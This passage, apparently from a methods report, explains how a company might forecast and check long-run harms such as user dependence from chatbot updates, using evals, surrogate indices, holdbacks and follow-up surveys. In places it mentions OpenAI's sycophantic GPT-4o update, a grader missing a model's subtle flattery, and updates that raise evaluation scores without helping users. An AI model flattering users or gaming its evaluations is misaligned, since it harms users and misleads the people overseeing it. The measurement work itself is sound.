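Testing an update takes a few weeks for the support chatbot but six months here, which is longer than most versions of GPT-4o stayed in use. Even with an R-squared of 0.9, more than half of all updates would need the test, and the results would come too late.

The rule also treats every increase in harm alike, whether it affects one user in a thousand or one in ten. A company could replace the rule's threshold of zero with the largest increase it would tolerate. If that were 0.2 points, it could release an update when the share of harmful replies fell by at least 0.87 points, and 27 percent of updates would qualify. If it instead wanted no more than a 1 percent chance of any increase, the share would have to fall by at least 5.45 points, and about one update in 250 would qualify.

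### A grader that treats the models differently

These calculations assume that errors in the eval are random, but a grader can also be more accurate for one model than for another, as when the judge missed the new model's subtler flattery. Suppose the support chatbot's grader passes 90 percent of good replies and fails 95 percent of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as (0.90 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.7 points.

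Suppose that the grader recognises only 87 percent of the new model's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and that 65 percent of the new model's replies are good. The grader then misses a further 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, so the improvement of +2.0 appears as 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25. Grading more replies would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. If the company knew only that the grader's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between the models, the observed −0.25 would be consistent with any true effect between −3.8 and +3.2.

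When harmful replies are rare, a change in the rate of false alarms is the greater danger. Suppose 1 percent of the old model's replies and 2 percent of the new model's encourage dependence. The grader catches 90 percent of these replies for both models, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the old model's harmless replies and 4 percent of the new model's. In total, it flags 5.85 percent of the old model's replies and 5.72 percent of the new model's, so the new model looks slightly better even though it encourages dependence twice as often.

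Schultzberg proposes correcting the grader's bias by having people label a sample of replies from both models, which shows how accurate the grader is on each. Subtracting the variance of random errors does not remove this bias.

### Errors that two measures share

The noise correction described so far also requires that errors in the early effect be unrelated to errors in the outcome effect. That is plausible when the eval uses stored tasks and the outcome comes from live users. It is false for surrogates such as sessions per day, because the company measures them on the same people whose dependence it later surveys. If one group happens to include a few more lonely people, they distort both estimates.

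To show the problem, Sigerson and colleagues describe taking a set of past experiments and randomly reshuffling the record of who was in which group, so that no true effects remain. If two measures are correlated among users, their estimated effects will still be correlated across the experiments.

The distortion shrinks as the experiments get larger. Suppose that among users of the same model, each extra daily session is associated with 3 more points of dependence, but the updates' true effects on sessions and on dependence are unrelated, so the correct slope across updates is zero. Suppose also that daily sessions have a standard deviation of 2 across users, and that the true effects on sessions have a standard deviation of 0.1 across updates. A regression across many experiments with 1,000 people in each group would then estimate that updates add 1.3 points of dependence per extra session.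 With 10,000 people in each group, the estimate would be 0.2 points.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, derive the distortion exactly. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If an experiment splits *n* users evenly between two groups, then on average

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/*n*) × covariance among users.

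The simplest remedy is to estimate the last term from user data and subtract it, which brings the slope in the example back to zero. The subtraction assumes that the covariance among users is the same in every experiment. When that is doubtful, the analyst can use a jackknife, which takes much more computing. It pairs each person's data with the average for everyone else in the same experiment, so that no individual's quirks affect both sides of a pair.

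A third method, limited information maximum likelihood, is more precise than subtraction but gives wrong answers if updates also affect the outcome directly. Subtraction still recovers the correct slope if these direct effects are unrelated to the updates' effects on the surrogate, but the slope then measures only the harm that passes through the surrogate.

Bibaut and colleagues applied the subtraction method to 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the slope relating short-term to long-term effects was about 50 percent steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the shared noise reduced the error in the estimated covariance by about 63 percent. They measured that error against the corrected estimate from the full data, so the result shows that the method is consistent in smaller samples more than that it is right. The sample sizes are also a concern,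 because a survey of dependence would reach far fewer than a million people per update.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues at Google (2023) used a slightly different method in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. They fitted a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects in each experiment as draws from a common distribution and the measured effects as those true effects plus noise of known size. In their 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, the errors in many early measures had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-run outcome. Such correlated errors can make a poor surrogate look fairly good. The paper illustrates this with simulated data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Because the errors have twice the variance of the true effects, the raw estimates have a correlation of about 0.53.

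Errors of this kind also undermine the decision rule. Schultzberg simulated a case in which the true R-squared was 0.6 and the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The estimated R-squared was 0.98, and 11.6 percent of the changes shipped under the rule did no good, more than the promised maximum of 10 percent.

### The best measure depends on the experiment

Tripuraneni and colleagues also show that no single early measure is best for every experiment. What matters for a decision is the correlation between the measured early effect and the true long-run effect, which is

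correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true early effects).

In a hypothetical example, effects on daily sessions have a true correlation of 0.3 with effects on long-run dependence, and effects on a two-week questionnaire have a true correlation of 0.8. In an experiment of a given size, the ratio of noise variance to the variance of true effects is 0.25 for sessions and 15 for the questionnaire. Measured effects on sessions then predict the long-run effects better, with a correlation of 0.27 against 0.20 for the questionnaire. With ten times as many users, both noise ratios fall to a tenth, and the questionnaire predicts much better, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.30 for sessions. A company that wants to forecast harm from the more relevant measure therefore has to run larger experiments, and poor prediction in a small trial is no reason to drop a questionnaire.

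*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this reasoning to experiments that also measure the outcome. It combines the early measure and the outcome, with weights that depend on how closely effects on the two have correlated in past experiments. For a company that surveyed some users at six months, combining the two would be better than discarding either.

### Records that mix or omit updates

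Adding more past updates improves the estimates only if they are of the same kind. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of change. The average effect on both the eval and the outcome is −3 in the first class and +3 in the second. Within each class, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so the eval can't help a company choose between two changes of the same class. Pooling the classes still produces an R-squared of 0.81, but only because one class is better than the other on both measures.

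A more realistic simulation mixes small prompt changes, for which the R-squared is 0.72, with replacements of the whole model, for which it is 0.02. The R-squared for the pooled data is 0.27. Schultzberg used the pooled data to set a rule with a 5 percent limit on errors, then applied it to the model replacements. Under this rule, 9.8 percent of them shipped, and 10.6 percent of those did no good. A rule based on model replacements alone would have sent all of them to an A/B test.

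The mixture is more dangerous when it is hidden. In another simulation, one change in five followed a weaker and shifted relation, but nothing marked which ones. The estimated R-squared was about right for the mixture, but 26 percent of the changes shipped under the rule were failures, against a limit of 10 percent. In a real record, an update that teaches a model to raise its ratings in a new way could be one of these hidden changes.

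Records are also incomplete, because a company normally runs an A/B test only on candidates that have already done well in its evals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This filter can make an eval look more predictive than it is, even though one might expect the narrower range of eval effects to make it look less predictive. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects have a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 0.5, and the company tests only candidates with above-average eval results. The variance of the observed eval effects falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves about 0.05, and dividing by such a small number raises the estimated R-squared to its maximum of 1, although the true figure before filtering was 0.6. The company can correct for the filter if it recorded the rule it used, but a decision based on testers' impressions would be hard to reconstruct.

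### The rule applied to headlines

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on the Upworthy archive of headline experiments. Excluding tests with faulty randomisation or too few views left 183, and each contributed one change of headline. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

Noise was a minor problem, because 93 percent of the observed variation in the ratings and 74 percent of that in clicks was real. Even so, the corrected R-squared was only 0.023. To be 90 percent sure of more clicks, a new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore required every headline to be tested before it could ship.

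This result is reassuring about the rule, which did not act on an uninformative eval, but it is weak evidence about evals in general. A headline can attract clicks by withholding information, so clarity was never a promising predictor of clicks. When Persson and colleagues had the same model predict click rates directly, it at least got the direction of an effect right. The eval measured clarity well, but clarity was the wrong thing to measure, as helpfulness might be if the harm is dependence. Splitting the headlines into ten types did not help either, because each type had between 9 and 27 tests, too few to show a relation in any of them.

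### Matching an update to similar ones

One way to handle a mixed record is to use only the past experiments that resemble the new one. *Many Hands Make Light Work* does this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, each with daily average effects on one or more business measures. The researchers used a regression to predict the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19, with each measure in each experiment as one data point. To forecast a new experiment, they fitted the regression only to past cases in which the effect had followed a similar path over time, whatever its size. Using about a quarter of the record usually worked best.

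The DoorDash data also contain evidence against the surrogate index's assumptions. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relation were linear, treatment effects would change from early to late days in the same way as average outcomes in the control group. The researchers rejected this hypothesis (p = 0.00002). They also ran roughly 1,000 further tests, each comparing the 50 experiments most similar to a given one with the rest. In about 77 percent of these tests, the two groups followed significantly different patterns, so a single mapping for all experiments would have been wrong.

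The researchers then imitated real use by ordering the experiments by date, training on the first 50 to 140, and forecasting the next 50. Regressing later effects on earlier effects gave smaller errors than predicting each group's average outcome and taking the difference. They had no data on individual users, so they could not compare their method with the surrogate index. Their theory assumes experiments so large that noise is negligible, and they forecast each measure from its own earlier values over a few weeks. All three conditions would be harder to meet when forecasting dependence.

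The method needs at least as many past experiments as early measures, and preferably far more. With 14 daily effects and an intercept, the minimum is 15 experiments. If only a quarter of past experiments are similar enough to use, the minimum rises to 60.

### Too few updates

Schultzberg's simulations use records of 100 to 400 past changes. With a limit of 5 percent, the share of shipped changes that did no good averaged about 3 percent. But a company has only one record, and its estimates may be off by chance.

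| Past changes in the record | Chance that the rule exceeds its 5 percent limit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 400 | 6% |

In the worst simulated record, the error rate was 16.8 percent.

Large online platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, so they could assemble records of this size for short outcomes. Model updates are far rarer. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that rate it would need 20 years to collect 100. Five updates provide almost no evidence about whether evaluations predict harm. Even if the updates' effects on evaluations and on harm were unrelated and measured without error, one in twenty sets of five updates would show an R-squared above 0.77.

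Counting smaller updates helps somewhat. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to ChatGPT's everyday "Instant" models between January 22 and May 28, 2026, or about 14 a year. At that rate, reaching 100 would still take seven years, and the company would have to keep a randomly chosen control group on the earlier version for six months each time. The changes also differ in kind. One altered only the model's standing instructions to make it more conversational, another cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and a third improved the writing style while removing a separate editing feature.

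The record would also lack the most harmful updates, because companies withdraw them early, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

### Whether smaller changes can fill the gap

A developer makes many more changes to a model than it releases. OpenAI describes testing many minor adjustments to training separately and then combining them into one update. A developer could also write dozens of alternative instructions for the same model in an afternoon. If it randomly assigned users to these variants and surveyed them six months later, it could have 100 data points within a year.

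The first difficulty is that small changes have small effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose the true effects of such variants on dependence have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 1,000 users in each group, only 8 percent of the variation in the estimated effects would come from differences in the true effects. To raise this to half, the company would need 11,250 users in each group, or 2.25 million people for 100 separate experiments. All of them would have to answer the questionnaire after six months. A shared control group would nearly halve the number of people needed, but chance differences in that group would then affect every estimate, and this would violate the correction's assumption that experiments do not share users.

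The second difficulty is that a relation between evaluation results and long-run harm learned from small changes may not hold for full updates. A new instruction to be warmer changes a model's tone but leaves its other habits the same, whereas retraining can change many habits at once, including some nobody intended to change. Schultzberg's simulation of prompt changes and model replacements, which uses invented figures, shows what could happen if a company applied a relation learned from one kind of change to the other. No published data show how much the two kinds differ in their relation to long-run harm.

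Adjustments may also interact when combined. Each component of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had looked beneficial alone, so even a perfect record of the effects of single adjustments might not have predicted their joint effect. The company could test whether effects usually add up by including some random combinations of adjustments among its variants.

Small changes are most useful for forecasting the effects of other small changes. A company that had tested 100 variants of its instructions could reasonably apply the results to the next variant for the same model. It could extend them to small fine-tunes (light additional training) only after checking that some past fine-tunes showed the same relationship between early measures and later harm. For a new model, the variants could still help identify useless early measures, since a measure that fails to predict harm across simple changes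 is unlikely to do better across complicated ones.

A company could also learn the relation in two stages. The first stage, from evals of the model's replies to dependence after two weeks, needs only short experiments, so the company could build up a record of it fairly quickly. The second stage, from two weeks to six months, would still depend on a handful of long experiments. These would be too few to estimate a new relation, but Sigerson and colleagues consider even one or a few worthwhile for checking the forecasts of an existing index.

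## Following users up and reporting the score

Before releasing an update, a company can test its forecasting method on outcomes it has already observed. After the release, it can compare the forecast with what happens to users.

### Tests before release

The company can give users the dependence questionnaire at two months as well as at six. Suppose it kept the experiment on its previous update running for two months. It can learn from past users how the first two weeks relate to dependence at two months, forecast the previous update's effect at that point, and compare the forecast with the observed effect. Athey and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which an intermediate outcome stands in for the long-run one. If the forecast was 1 point and the observed effect was 3, the surrogates missed most of the effect within two months, and the company has little reason to trust them over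 six. A close match is less conclusive, because some harms may begin only in the third month and the next update may work differently.

If the company has six-month scores from any past experiment, it can test surrogacy directly by regressing those scores on the surrogates, the users' prior characteristics and an indicator for the new model. If surrogacy holds, the indicator's coefficient is zero. To test comparability, the company pools the experiment with the historical sample and replaces the new-model indicator with one for the experiment. The Riverside data failed this test, yet the forecast of the programme's effect was close. A failed comparability test is therefore not enough reason to discard the forecast, but it is a reason to check whether the gap between the samples differs between the experiment's two groups.

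These tests need large experiments. With 1,000 users in each group and surrogates that explain a fifth of the variation in dependence scores, the coefficient in the surrogacy test has a standard error of 0.6 points. The test would miss a 1.7-point gap about one time in five, even though that gap is as large as the whole forecast. The company should therefore publish the coefficient and its confidence interval, since a pass could just mean that the experiment was too small to detect a gap.

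### Holdbacks and staggered releases

When the company releases the update, it can keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdback, on the old model. This group shows how today's users would have fared without the update. Sigerson and colleagues report that holdbacks are expensive to build and maintain and deny some users what may be a better product, so platforms tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

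The holdback should be a sample of all users, including those who join later. Short experiments include too many very active people and leave out anyone who did not open the product during the test. An update might have little effect on daily users whose habits are already fixed and a much larger effect on people who are just starting to use a chatbot.

A staggered release, in which random groups get the new model on different dates, is easier to arrange but gives less information. If the last group switches after ten weeks, the company can compare users of the new and old models only until then. At six months, it can only compare people who have had the new model for 26 weeks with people who have had it for 16. In the earlier example of a model that adds one point of dependence every two weeks, the true effect at six months was 7.5 points, but these two groups would differ by only 1.8.

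The company can make its first check before six months have passed if it also makes forecasts for earlier dates. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes a 17-week experiment on a delivery platform, with forecasts for several horizons, such as four and six weeks. The observed effect on customer value over the last four weeks was 5.8 percent, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.7. The paper notes that even this long experiment missed effects that spread through the whole market, such as extra demand once deliveries became more reliable. A chatbot holdback would similarly miss harm to people who do not use the product.

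### Auditing updates released on evaluations alone

Some companies may release updates without an experiment if the evaluation results are good enough, as in Schultzberg's rule. They then observe outcomes only for the updates they test, which have middling results, so they stop learning whether good results still predict good outcomes. If developers find a way to raise the evaluation score without helping users, the updates with the best scores may become harmful while the middling ones behave as before. Schultzberg proves that the data from tested updates are compatible with any failure rate among the untested ones.

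The remedy is to audit a random selection of the updates that the rule would release untested. Each audit is an ordinary randomised experiment that runs alongside the release, so it causes no delay and only requires keeping a small group of users on the old version. The selection has to be random because updates that testers already had doubts about would not represent the rest.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, large gains on the evaluation no longer brought matching gains for users. Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 untested changes per period. Of these, 31 percent had no benefit, although the rule was meant to limit this share to at most 10 percent. A statistical monitor that used data only from the tested changes detected the problem in 1.7 percent of runs. When the company audited 40 percent of its untested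 releases, the same kind of monitor detected it in 96 percent of runs, typically after three and a half periods.

At that rate, detection takes about 27 audits. A developer that makes 14 changes a year to its everyday models would need two years to collect them, even if it released every change untested and audited them all. The last results would take another six months. Auditing a random selection of changes makes sense for a company that makes hundreds of small ones. For model updates, a developer should keep a holdback every time and treat each result mainly as a check on that update.

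### Following up a random subset

The company does not need six-month scores from everyone. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (Kallus and Mao, 2020) considers an experiment in which researchers know everyone's surrogates but only some people's long-run outcomes. Because the people with known outcomes come from both treatment groups, the analyst can estimate the effect without assuming surrogacy. The surrogates only make the estimate more precise.

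A simplified version of their estimator starts from the surrogate index and corrects it. Suppose the index gives the usual forecast of 1.7 points. Six months later the company surveys a random sample of users of each model. Users of the new model score 0.9 points higher than their index on average, and users of the old model 0.1 points higher. The corrected estimate is

1.7 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.5 points.

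The correction removes, on average, any error in the short-to-long mapping, and it is close to zero if the mapping was right. The company has to calculate the correction separately for each model. Liu and colleagues show that fitting a single equation to the surveyed users of both treatments gives a biased estimate when surrogacy fails.

The gain in precision depends on how well the surrogates predict the outcome. Suppose the experiment has 20,000 users in each group, the company surveys 1,000 from each, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

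| Share of variation in dependence that the surrogates explain | Standard error (points) | Users per group for the same precision without surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1,400 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 2,300 |

All three standard errors are larger than the forecast's 0.27 because much of the forecast's precision comes from assuming surrogacy. Athey and colleagues calculate that in Riverside, with six quarters of surrogates, this assumption alone would cut the standard error by two-thirds.

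Partial follow-up still requires the company to have assigned the models at random. Among people with the same model, surrogates and characteristics, the scores the company obtains must also be like the scores it does not obtain. Every kind of user must have some chance of being surveyed, although the chances can differ. For example, the company could survey heavy users more often and give each of them less weight in the analysis. It still has to wait six months for the scores, so partial follow-up can correct a forecast but cannot replace it at the time of release.

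### How many users a check needs

The size of a holdback depends on the harm. Statisticians usually plan for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If a harm affects a share *p*₀ of users of the old model and *p*₁ of users of the new one, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

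The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For an average score, the term in square brackets becomes twice the variance, and the difference in averages replaces *p*₁ − *p*₀.

| Increase to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| Average dependence, by 1.7 points | 1,200 |
| Average dependence, by 1 point | 3,500 |
| Share of users above a clinical cut-off, from 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
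| Share of users above a clinical cut-off, from 0.1% to 0.12% | 431,000 |

The harm becomes a fifth more common in both of the last two rows, but detecting the increase takes ten times as many people for the rarer harm. These numbers include only people whose outcomes the company learns. If only one in five answers a questionnaire, the company has to contact 215,000 people per group to detect a rise from 1 to 1.2 percent.

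The groups can differ in size. To detect that same rise, the company could keep about 22,000 people on the old model and follow 220,000 on the new one. This halves the number of people it holds back but more than doubles the total number it has to follow. No matter how many people it follows on the new model, the company needs to hold back at least 19,400.

Checking the forecast is harder than detecting an effect, because the company must test whether the observed effect differs from 1.7 points rather than from zero. It can compare the average prediction error between the two groups, as in the correction above. If the surrogates explain a fifth of the variation in scores, the company needs about 3,500 users per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point error in the forecast.

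### People who stop answering or switch products

Random sampling protects the comparison only if the people in the sample answer. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) explains that dropout is fairly harmless if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, it is unrelated to their outcomes. That is hard to believe when the outcome is dependence, because someone who can't stop using the chatbot may be ashamed to answer, and someone who gave it up months ago may see no reason to. *Identification and Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects with Monotone Missing* (2025) adds that long studies tend to lose people stage by stage, so the date that matters most has the least data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that volunteers for long chatbot studies may be unrepresentative, and that people who know they are being recorded may use a chatbot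 differently.

The bias is greatest when one model causes more dropout than the other. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. In the one with 766 participants, 32 people left during the debunking conversation, three left during a conversation about something else, and none left while reading a list of facts. The people who left may have been the hardest to persuade.

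The researchers used Lee bounds, which show how much such dropout could matter. The method assumes that the treatment affects dropout in only one direction, and it estimates the effect on people who would have answered in either group. Suppose that 80 percent of users of the old model answer the six-month questionnaire, but only 76 percent of users of the new one. To make the response rates equal, the company removes the 5 percent of the old model's respondents with the highest scores, then repeats the calculation removing the lowest 5 percent instead. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points, each removal shifts the old model's average by 1.6 points. An observed effect of 1.7 points then becomes a range of 0.1 to 3.3, before any allowance for chance. So a difference of four percentage points in response rates can create more uncertainty than the sampling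 error in a survey of 1,000 people per group. Spending on reminders and payments for respondents may therefore help more than spending on a larger sample.

The company should still survey people who stop using the product or move to a competitor, and should count them in the group to which it first assigned them. Otherwise a model that drives away people who are becoming dependent would look safer than it is.

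Others will get the new model even though the company assigned them to the old one, for example by opening a second account. This shrinks the measured difference between the groups. If the new model raises dependence by 2 points and a fifth of the holdback uses it anyway, the groups will differ by only 1.6 points. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes the standard remedy, which uses the original assignment as an instrument. Here the analyst divides 1.6 by 0.8, the difference between the groups in the share of people using the new model, to recover the 2 points. The result applies only to people who would use whichever model they were assigned, and it assumes that the assignment affects dependence only through the model people use.

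### Keeping people on the old model

A six-month holdback requires the company to keep running a model it would normally have retired. If the company moves the holdback users to the next version after ten weeks, the six-month comparison no longer measures the effect of staying on the old model. If the company has to fix a security flaw in the old model, it should make the same fix in the new one if possible, so that the fix doesn't affect the comparison.

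The holdback also raises an ethical objection, because a company normally releases an update that it thinks is better, and the holdback leaves some people on the version it thinks is worse. In the running example, the objection applies instead to giving people the update, because the new model is forecast to increase dependence, so those who get it are most in need of protection. In both cases, the argument for an experiment is strongest when the company does not know which model is better for people, and it weakens as results come in, as it did in the heart-drug trial.

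The company should decide in advance how many people to hold back, when to review the results and how large a difference would end the experiment. It should tell people about the experiment and let them leave it. People who switch groups dilute the comparison but do not bias it, provided the company still analyses them in their original group. Sample size also matters ethically, because a holdback far too small to detect the harm inconveniences people and teaches the company nothing. For rare and severe harms, a large enough experiment may be impossible to justify.

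### What to report

Medicine already has a guideline for reporting trials whose main outcome is a surrogate, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. It adapts nine items from the general checklist for randomised trials and adds two, because reliance on surrogates can leave readers uncertain about an intervention's benefits and poorly informed about its harms. For AI models, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts of misbehaviour before looking at the results. They suggest that developers publish both predictions and later checks in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

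A forecast of long-run harm needs more explanation than a forecast of misbehaviour, because so much of it depends on assumptions. The table shows what the chatbot company might publish. The dates, the response rate and the results of the earlier test are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | New model against the current one, with the same instructions and memory features |
| Harm | Average dependence score at six months, from 0 to 100 |
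| Forecast | Increase of 1.7 points |
| 95% sampling interval | 1.2 to 2.2 points |
| Interval if the mapping has changed by up to 1 point | 0.2 to 3.2 points |
| Break-even changes in the mapping | A fall of 1.7 points would cancel the forecast; a rise of 0.3 would take it to the company's limit of 2 points |
| Historical data | The company's own users, with logs from January to March 2026 and questionnaires six months later; three earlier versions of the model; 60% answered |
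| Earlier test | Previous update at two months: forecast 0.8 points, observed 1.4 (95% interval 0.3 to 2.5) |
| Dates of the checks | March 1, 2027 (two months) and July 5, 2027 (six months), with 3,500 users per group |

The sampling interval covers only errors due to the limited number of users. The wider interval also allows the old and new models' mappings to differ by up to 1 point in either direction, on average across the new model's users. The company has to justify that figure, ideally from the errors it found in earlier forecasts. If it cannot, readers can use the break-even changes to judge for themselves.

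The second break-even change is more useful than the first for a decision about harm. A rise of 0.3 points in the mapping is equivalent to about one user in eight moving one step towards agreement on one of the ten statements. The forecast is below the company's limit of 2 points, but a change that small would take it to the limit, and the sampling interval already extends above the limit. This report might justify a limited release with a large holdback, but not a full release.

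The age of the data matters differently from a change of model. If people's habits have changed since early 2026, the old mapping may be wrong for users of both models, and much of the error may cancel when the two models are compared, as in Riverside.

The company should settle the entries and the method of the later checks before it sees any long-run results, and should publish the outcome whatever it is. Otherwise it could choose a date that makes the results look good or announce only its successes.

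### Ranking models

Ranking different developers' models by their forecasts would be misleading, because each forecast is a change from the developer's own previous model. Suppose one update raises average dependence from 20 to 21.7 points and a competitor's raises it from 35 to 35.5. The competitor has the better score, although its users are much more dependent. The products may also attract different people, since someone who is already lonely is more likely to choose a companion app than a coding assistant.

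To rank models fairly, an outside organisation would need to recruit one group of people, assign them at random to the models, and use the same surrogates, questionnaire and dates for everyone. Even then, the ranking of two models could be wrong if the errors in their forecasts differ by more than the forecasts themselves. Suppose the forecast is 1.7 points for model A and 1.2 for model B. If the mapping understates A's harm by 0.2 points and B's by 1, the true effects are 1.9 and 2.2, and B is worse. If the mapping understated both by the same amount, the ranking would be right but both scores would be wrong. If the forecasts have independent standard errors of 0.27 points each, chance alone could also explain any difference smaller than about 0.75 points.

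Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, make the same distinction between ranking models and measuring their absolute quality. They used the scores of a cheap language-model judge to predict those of a more expensive one, GPT-5, on answers to 4,961 prompts from five versions of a chatbot. Averaged across their settings, the predictions ordered 94 percent of pairs of versions correctly. To test whether a mapping from the cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's, learned on one version, still worked for another, they collected a small sample of GPT-5's scores for each version and checked whether the average prediction error was zero. The mapping passed for three other versions but gave far too high a score to one deliberately made unhelpful. When a version fails the test, they either refit the mapping or don't report an absolute score for that version.

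An organisation that ranked chatbots on dependence should follow that rule, though it would be much harder to apply. Landesberg and Narayan could get the expensive verdict on an answer at once, but a dependence score takes six months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The organisation could publish a provisional ranking and withdraw any score that later failed its check. It could also avoid ranking models against each other when their intervals overlap after allowing for a plausible change in the mapping.

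A ranking also gives developers a reason to optimise for the score, which can make it less reliable even if nobody cheats. Under Schultzberg's rule with a 10 percent limit, only about 5 percent of the changes released untested in the main example are failures, because most clear the threshold easily. If a team keeps adjusting each change until it just passes, most releases end up near the threshold, where the risk is close to 10 percent. If the team finds adjustments that affect only the score, the risk can exceed the limit.

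Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run outcomes in several studies. Such a library would let outsiders check a developer's forecasts, and a small company could use it without collecting years of data. But a developer that knows the surrogates and their weights can train a model to do well on them. An outside organisation could publish its method and past results, keep some of the current surrogates secret, and replace those surrogates when follow-up showed they no longer predicted harm. It could also rank developers by how closely their earlier forecasts matched the six-month results, so that a forecast that was too optimistic would eventually lower the developer's ranking.
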